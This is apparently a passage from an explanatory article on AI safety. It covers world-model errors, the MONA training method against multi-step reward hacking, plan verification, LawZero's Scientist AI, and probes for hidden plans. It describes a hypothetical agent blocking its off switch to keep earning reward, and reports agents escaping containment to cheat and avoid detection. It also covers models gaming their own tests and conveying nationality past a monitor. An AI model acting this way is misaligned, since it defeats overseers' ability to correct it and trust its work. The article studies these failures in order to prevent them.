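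An agent can often avoid this last sort of error by checking the software version, or whether a variable is set, before asking for a preview. These checks take little effort and change nothing. The agent can also look up the date or choose a random number itself, then use the same value in both the preview and the real command.

The researchers think better training could fix the remaining three difficulties, which involve long outputs, misleading code and irrelevant instructions. Qwen-AgentWorld already did well on the last two.

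### Shorter rollouts and penalties for uncertainty

An agent can limit growing errors by predicting fewer steps. With 99% accuracy per step and independent errors, a five-step rollout has about a 95% chance of being entirely right. But an agent that looks five steps ahead will miss a danger that appears at the tenth. Wang and colleagues cite some methods that use short rollouts successfully and others that treat certain situations as more predictable, but they warn that a short horizon is not always safer. Dreamer's critic can account for events after the rollout ends, but it learns from the same world model's rollouts and may inherit the model's errors.

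Another remedy is to make the agent avoid predictions that may be unreliable. In one common method, researchers train several world models and subtract a penalty when they disagree:

adjusted value = average prediction − λ × disagreement

Suppose five models put the value of Rob's shortcut at 9, 7, 2, 9 and 3. The average is 6, which is higher than the corridor's 5. But the standard deviation is about 3, so if λ is 1, the adjusted value is about 3 and Rob takes the corridor. Models trained on the same data can easily share a mistake, though, so they could all wrongly predict 9. The penalty would then be zero, and Rob would take the shortcut.

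The evidence for such penalties is encouraging but limited. They have improved performance when agents learn from fixed recordings and can't test their predictions. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which more accurate uncertainty estimates also improved planning, but another found that these estimates can be unreliable enough to make an agent perform worse, and they can also fail when conditions change. According to the survey, better task performance doesn't by itself show that an agent is physically safer. If the penalty is too large, the agent never tries the actions that would show whether its world model is right.

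A penalty also addresses a different problem from the feasibility evaluator described earlier, which rejects unreachable targets. Rob's shortcut leads to a reachable place, so the evaluator wouldn't reject it.

### Replanning and learning from real outcomes

Frequent replanning, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, prevents the errors in one rollout from carrying over to the next. But it doesn't change the world model, so if Rob returns to the mail room with an empty cup, he will plan a route across the wet floor again.

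Replanning can't help if the first action is irreversible, such as deleting a system folder. Replanning also takes time. If a robot moves at two metres per second and takes half a second to act on what it observes, it travels a metre before it can respond to an obstacle. Whether it can stop in time therefore matters more than how often it replans.

To correct its world model, the agent needs data from the situations its policy leads to. Ha and Schmidhuber propose a loop in which the agent acts in the real environment, the world model learns from the results, and the policy trains on the improved model. This helps prevent the policy from exploiting the model's errors, because the agent tries the overrated behaviour in the real environment and records that it fails. One round of the loop was enough in their experiments. However, the agent may have to make each mistake at least once, which is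 acceptable in a video game but could harm patients in a hospital.

The records must also be accurate. Suppose Rob decides to cross the wet floor, but a safety system stops him. If the record shows that he crossed it without spilling anything, further training will make his world model predict fewer spills on wet floors. Wang and colleagues therefore stress the difference between the action an agent proposed and the one it carried out.

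### Real sandboxes

When working with software, an agent can often run a command in a sandbox instead of predicting its result. This avoids prediction errors such as mistaking a faulty routine for a familiar one or losing count in a long output. The sandbox can also stop a script that exceeds a time limit, so the agent doesn't need to predict how long the script would take.

A sandbox is still a model of the real computer and may differ from it in an important way. If the project variable were set in the sandbox but not on the real computer, the clean-up script would delete the right files in the sandbox and the wrong ones on the real computer. A sandbox with the same variables and software as the real computer would reveal the mistake. Even an exact copy can't show how an outside service will respond later, and one successful run doesn't rule out a different result when processes finish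 in another order.

Sandboxes also take time to set up and reset, which is one reason developers want text-based world models. A reasonable compromise is to use a world model to discard obviously bad commands and a sandbox to test any command that could do serious damage. Imgrund and colleagues recommend treating the world model as untrusted and limiting the time and memory that real commands can use. However, stopping a program halfway when it reaches a limit can leave files in an inconsistent state.

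### Tests on physical systems

A robot has no exact sandbox, and Wang and colleagues found only limited evidence from physical machines. In one experiment they describe, Domberg and Schildbach used a world model to monitor a real quadcopter. At each step, the monitor compared the predicted state with the observed one:

error = ‖predicted state − observed state‖

A large prediction error could reveal an unexpected force on the aircraft, but the error alone doesn't show whether the cause is a gust of wind, a faulty sensor or a poor world model. The experiment tested detection, not whether the aircraft could recover in time.

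Other projects tested ways to intervene. One placed a safety filter between a learned controller and a small radio-controlled car. The filter changes commands only as much as needed to keep the car within a set of safe states, and the researchers tested it under disturbances absent from training. Recovery RL gave a robot separate policies for completing its task and getting out of risky situations, and tested them on physical obstacle avoidance. Both projects are evidence that an intervention can work on real hardware, but neither isolated the effect of errors in a learned world model.

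Wang and colleagues recommend that safety filters use sensors and models partly separate from the planner's. If both depend on a camera that can't see an obstacle, the planner may choose a route through it and the filter may let the robot proceed.

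## Limiting, inspecting and verifying an agent's plans

Fixing errors in a world model can make an agent more dangerous if its objective is bad. Suppose Rob earns a point for every cup of coffee he delivers, whether or not Sam wants it. He has time for ten deliveries a day, but Sam will switch him off after the third unwanted cup. Rob could prevent this by blocking the way to the switch, which takes as long as one delivery.

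| Course | Prediction if the model leaves out Sam's reaction | Prediction of an accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee all day | 10 points | 3 points |
| Block the way to the switch, then deliver coffee | 9 points | 9 points |

With the first model, Rob delivers coffee until Sam stops him, but with the accurate one, he blocks the way to the switch. This doesn't require a desire to survive, because Rob would lose points if he were shut down and the accurate model includes that loss.

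In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Observing such behaviour isn't enough to identify its cause. When Google DeepMind's safety team investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself, they found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour (Shah and Farquhar, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*).

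### Rewarding one step at a time

One way to limit an agent's plans is to change how it learns them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method for preventing multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy with at least two steps that pay off only in combination. For example, blocking the switch earns Rob nothing and delivering unwanted coffee earns him three points, but doing both earns him nine.

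MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a that maximises

immediate reward + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. The overseer may be a person, a program or another model. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

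One of the paper's test environments, Camera Dropbox, shows the difference. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both boxes.

Suppose the intended route takes 5 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 12. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the total rewards:

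- Intended route: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95
- Blocking the camera: 2 − 0.12 = 1.88

MONA compares only the first steps. After a good first step, the overseer expects the agent to finish the intended task in 4 more steps, which is worth 0.96. If the agent instead pushes a box towards the camera, the intended task will take, say, 7 more steps, which is worth 0.93. Each first step also costs 0.01:

- Towards the hole: −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95
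- Towards the camera: −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92

The agent therefore learns to move towards the hole. The overseer doesn't need to know about the camera trick, because pushing a box towards the camera just looks like a detour.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a diagram of which events influence which rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward that follows its action, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent could therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but not by preparing a trick for later.

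MONA restricts the agent's incentives but not its knowledge, so the agent may still have an accurate world model and be able to predict that blocking the camera would increase its reward. Richens and colleagues proved that agents with only immediate goals need not encode a world model, but this result does not apply to a MONA agent, because approval can direct it towards distant goals.

### Tests on programming, loans and a camera

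Two of the experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. The model received the same rewards under both training methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let the second step's reward influence what the model learned to do in the first.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and instructed the model to program badly to leave room for improvement during training.

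After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

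In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised references to nationality. The researchers invented the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was

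0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, even though the monitor found almost no references to nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply while MONA's hardly changed, so the ordinary model's summaries must have conveyed nationality indirectly.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), independent researcher Heath took exact figures for Camera Dropbox from data that the original researchers had released. Heath also tested a version of MONA that learned its approval from examples.

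| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best short run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the released data contain, but Heath didn't repeat the full training. The original team also started MONA with a network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior, which shows that the method can remove the trick as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

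The researchers also built an environment in which two agents bid in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't settle on it, so the experiment didn't clearly show whether MONA would prevent it.

### Where the approval comes from

The ideal approval in Camera Dropbox came from a program that had already computed the intended solution, but real overseers know less. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well. MONA allows this because developers can extend the agent's horizon from one step to several and leave the overseer to judge the consequences beyond it. Longer horizons generally made the agent more capable but also more likely to block the camera.

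Heath's approval came from two small classifiers, each trained on examples of actions in the environment:

approval = estimated chance of intended behaviour − estimated chance of hacking

In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task in only about one episode in eight, and an agent that fails that often has few chances to hack. Heath's run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations were run only once. It is therefore unclear whether longer training would have produced the intended behaviour or brought the hacking back.

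Basing approval on outcomes can also bring hacking back. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the score for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The model learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to consider nationality. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer beforehand.

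This conflicts with the best remedy for a faulty world model, which is to learn from real outcomes. Developers could use outcomes to improve an agent's predictions while keeping them out of its rewards. They would also have to be careful about giving the overseer a better predictor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market about the loan summaries. Traders might notice the indirect references to nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

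### What MONA gives up

An overseer can't approve of a good idea that nobody understands in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible for an agent to learn with MONA. The agent can still outperform its teachers to some extent. They prove that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting state, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert from every state and may do better.

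MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could have written a program that listed the answers needed to pass its tests. Shorter steps make such tricks easier for an overseer to recognise, but a very capable agent might do serious harm in a single short step. An agent may also unintentionally complete the first half of a longer hack because that half looks good by itself, and then need only a short, rewarding step to finish it.

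Developers may be reluctant to accept weaker performance to prevent hacks they haven't seen. Farquhar and colleagues largely agree about current systems, and recommend better monitoring first. They want the method ready for later systems, which may hack their rewards without people noticing or resist correction as Rob does in the opening example. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar still described MONA as an alternative to the team's usual approach of strengthening the overseer, and said most of the effort in that area was going into debate, in which AI systems argue opposing positions.

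### Checking a plan against a specification

An accurate world model also lets people check an agent's plans before it acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a general scheme for this. The scheme combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the chance that the system violates the specification.

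Suppose the specification allows Rob at most a 1% chance of spilling coffee on a trip. According to the world model, each crossing of a wet floor causes a spill between 0.1% and 0.5% of the time. The verifier uses the higher figure:

| Plan | Highest chance of a spill | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the wet floor once | 0.5% | Accept |
| Cross it four times | 1 − 0.995⁴ ≈ 2% | Reject |

Unlike a single rollout, the verifier's limit covers everything the world model allows, including unlikely accidents.

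The obvious weakness is that the world model can be wrong. If the real chance of a spill is 5% per crossing, the verifier accepts a plan with five times the permitted risk, even though its arithmetic is correct. Model exploitation may make this worse if the agent searches for the most rewarding plan that the verifier will accept.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses this by proposing a world model that covers all the future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. Such a model can rank plans in the wrong order and still be safe, provided it never understates a risk. It only has to describe what the specification and the system's use require, not the whole world. But too much caution makes the agent useless. If Rob's model allowed for a 5% chance of a spill at every crossing, the verifier would reject both plans.

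The specification can be incomplete as well. One that mentions only spills would accept Rob's plan to block the way to the off switch.

The 2024 paper describes a family of approaches, not a finished system. Some existing machines, such as the radio-controlled car with a safety filter, use a similar principle in a narrow setting. These approaches would be much harder to apply to an agent that sends emails and writes software, because the world model would have to include the people and services that the agent affects.

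### A predictor that pursues no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed separating prediction from action. Their Scientist AI would explain and predict events without trying to bring them about. People could use it for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely, and as a guardrail for other agents. For example, if a software agent proposed to delete a folder, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a simple program would block the deletion if the estimate was too high.

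Bengio's nonprofit LawZero published a mathematical safety case for the design in July 2026. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the training has two important features. First, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals and biases. This might also reduce self-delusion such as the case of the invented author "Maxwell". Second, training never rewards the system for the effects its answers have on the world. LawZero calls the resulting property consequence invariance.

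With consequence invariance, a Scientist AI would gain nothing in training from a self-fulfilling forecast, such as the one that would close the coffee shop. People might still act on the forecast, so it could affect the shop even if the AI had no incentive to cause that effect. The 2025 paper also considers restricting the system to counterfactual questions, which would limit this influence.

A harder problem is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent. If somebody asked an honest Scientist AI how many points Rob would earn from each course of action, it would correctly answer 3 and 9. A few lines of code could then select the larger number and send Rob to block the way to the switch. LawZero proposes leaving all actions to separate code that people can audit, with a guardrail that estimates the risk of each answer and withholds those above a limit. Separating the code makes the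 dangerous part of the system easier to find and inspect, but the guardrail still needs a definition of harm that includes interfering with the switch. It also can't protect against someone who takes the predictor and removes the guardrail.

LawZero's main mathematical claim is that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in its training would favor this. The argument depends on those conditions, and researchers would need to test whether a large trained system meets them.

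The guardrail could also be expensive. When he launched LawZero, Bengio said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He planned to demonstrate the method on open models first, then seek the resources to train a system as large as the leading ones. Canada has since committed C$150 million to the project and Germany has announced €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero was still developing the system at the time of that report.

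### Plans that people can read, and plans they can't

A verifier or guardrail can check only what it receives. People and programs can read an agent's to-do list or commitment record, but these may not include everything the agent will do. Rob's list might include "deliver coffee" but omit blocking the switch.

The loan experiment shows that a model's text can be incomplete even when training doesn't penalize openness. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality, and its decisions still depended on it. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

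Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Shah and Farquhar argue that this text is often an unreliable account of how a model handled an easy task, but is likely to be informative when the task is too difficult for the model to complete without it. They are also preparing for future models whose reasoning people can't monitor this way.

Unwritten plans matter for safety because they can affect what an agent does before any text reveals them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" at the line break, a reader would have seen the choice only at the end of the line. The delay is harmless in a poem, but a monitor that detects a plan from its effects may be too late if an early effect is irreversible.

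The unwritten plans that researchers have found in language models usually extend over only a few words or a line. An agent that works for days can't rely on its attention cache, so it has good reason to write long plans down. But it can follow a plan consistently without storing it. If training has given the model a lasting tendency to avoid correction, it could work out a similar plan afresh in every session, much as MuZero can keep to a route without saving it. Searching the agent's files would not reveal such a plan.

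To detect such a plan, researchers need tools that examine an agent's internal activity. Google already uses probes to help prevent people from misusing Gemini. Misuse is comparatively easy to detect because developers can collect and label examples of harmful requests. Researchers could also label the Sokoban network's plans by checking where the agent later went. They have far fewer confirmed examples of a model that intends to resist correction. Shah and Farquhar say that evaluations that withstand deliberate deception by a model would be hugely important but seem very hard to build.

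Methods that don't need labels also have drawbacks. Sparse autoencoders, for example, extract features like those in the Haiku study, but Shah and Farquhar's team moved most of its effort away from them after mainly negative results on practical tasks.

Even a good probe would raise many false alarms if dangerous plans were rare. For example, if one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe flags 90% of dangerous plans and 1% of safe ones, then out of a million plans it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,999. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Shutting an agent down at every alarm would make it useless. Pausing it for a closer check only when it is about to do something irreversible would disrupt its work much less, and that is also when a missed plan would do the most damage.
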